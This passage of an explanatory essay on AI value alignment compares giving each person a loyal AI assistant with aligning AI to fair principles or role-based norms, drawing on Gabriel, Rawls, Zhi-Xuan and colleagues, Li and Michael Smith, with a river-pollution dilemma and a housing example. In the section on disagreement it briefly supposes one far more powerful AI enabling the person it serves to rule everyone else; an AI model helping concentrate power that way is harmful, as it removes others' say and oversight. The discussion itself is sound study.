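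Even equal and perfectly loyal assistants can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose 100 farmers live along a river. Dumping waste in it saves a farmer €1,000 and costs every farmer, including him, €20. Each assistant sees that its own farmer gains €980 by dumping, whatever the others do. If all of them dump, each farmer gets

€1,000 − 100 × €20 = −€1,000

The assistants could avoid this by agreeing on a fine of more than €980 for dumping, and they might be better at negotiating such agreements than people are. But somebody would have to enforce the fine on farmers who refused to sign, so giving everyone an AI reduces the need for shared rules without removing it.

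### Fair principles and social roles

Gabriel looks for fair principles to prevent some people from imposing their values on others through AI. People with different moral beliefs should be able to endorse these principles on reflection, but the principles need not come from the true moral theory. He also distinguishes the minimal aim of following some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the larger aim of following the best set. Copying a decent person might achieve the minimal aim, but the AI could still fall far short of the larger one.

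Rawls' work suggests that one way to find fair principles is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In Marta's town, someone who didn't know whether she was the nurse or belonged to an old family would have little reason to accept a rule that put old families first. She might prefer a rule based on need and time on the waiting list. She could still be unsure how to weigh the two, and people who agree on fairness in general often disagree about such details.

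Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI with norms that suit its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate those norms. An AI that allocates flats would follow the norms of a good housing officer. It would explain its decisions, allow appeals and apply the same criteria to everybody, including Marta. Marta's own AI would follow the norms of a good assistant. It could rightly favour her and would serve her purposes, including ones the town finds odd, but it would not lie to her publisher or read her daughter's diary.

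Li (2026) extends this to hospitals in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while physicians may focus on correct diagnosis and treatment, so averaging their preferences could misrepresent both. But both professions accept principles such as respecting patients' autonomy and not doing harm, and an AI could start from those. Li also warns that negotiating norms takes time and organisation, so groups with less of either could lose out.

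Existing roles can also be unjust. A good bank clerk in the 1950s might have refused a married woman a loan without her husband's signature, and an AI that followed the norms of that role would have done the same. Norms can therefore get locked in, just as one person's values can, unless the people they affect can renegotiate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

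### Where the two sides disagree

Someone who wants each person to have their own AI and someone who wants AI to follow fair principles could easily agree about Marta's letters. Their disagreement about more powerful systems depends partly on how evenly they expect power to be spread among AIs. If many systems stay roughly equal, a world of personal assistants might be like one where everyone has a good lawyer. If one system becomes far more powerful than the rest, the person it serves could end up ruling everyone else, even if the original plan was modest.

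They also disagree about whether a preference needs a justification. On one view, Marta's wish to favour old families and the nurse's wish both count simply because they hold them, so the two should bargain. On the other, Marta's wish about how to treat the nurse counts only if she could defend it to the nurse. Bargaining works badly for people who have little to bargain with, while requiring a defence means somebody must judge which defences are good enough.

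It is also unclear whether people can agree on norms. A sceptic might expect the negotiations to fail and whoever runs them to decide instead, less openly than a named ruler would. Town councils give some reason for hope, because they adopt housing rules without first agreeing on morality. But those rules cover familiar problems, and voters can change them at the next election. Norms for a very powerful AI would have to cover situations that nobody has seen.

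Michael Smith expects that full reflection would lead everyone to want the same things. If he is right, an AI that correctly worked out what its person would want after full reflection would give the nurse the same place on the waiting list, whoever the town had picked.
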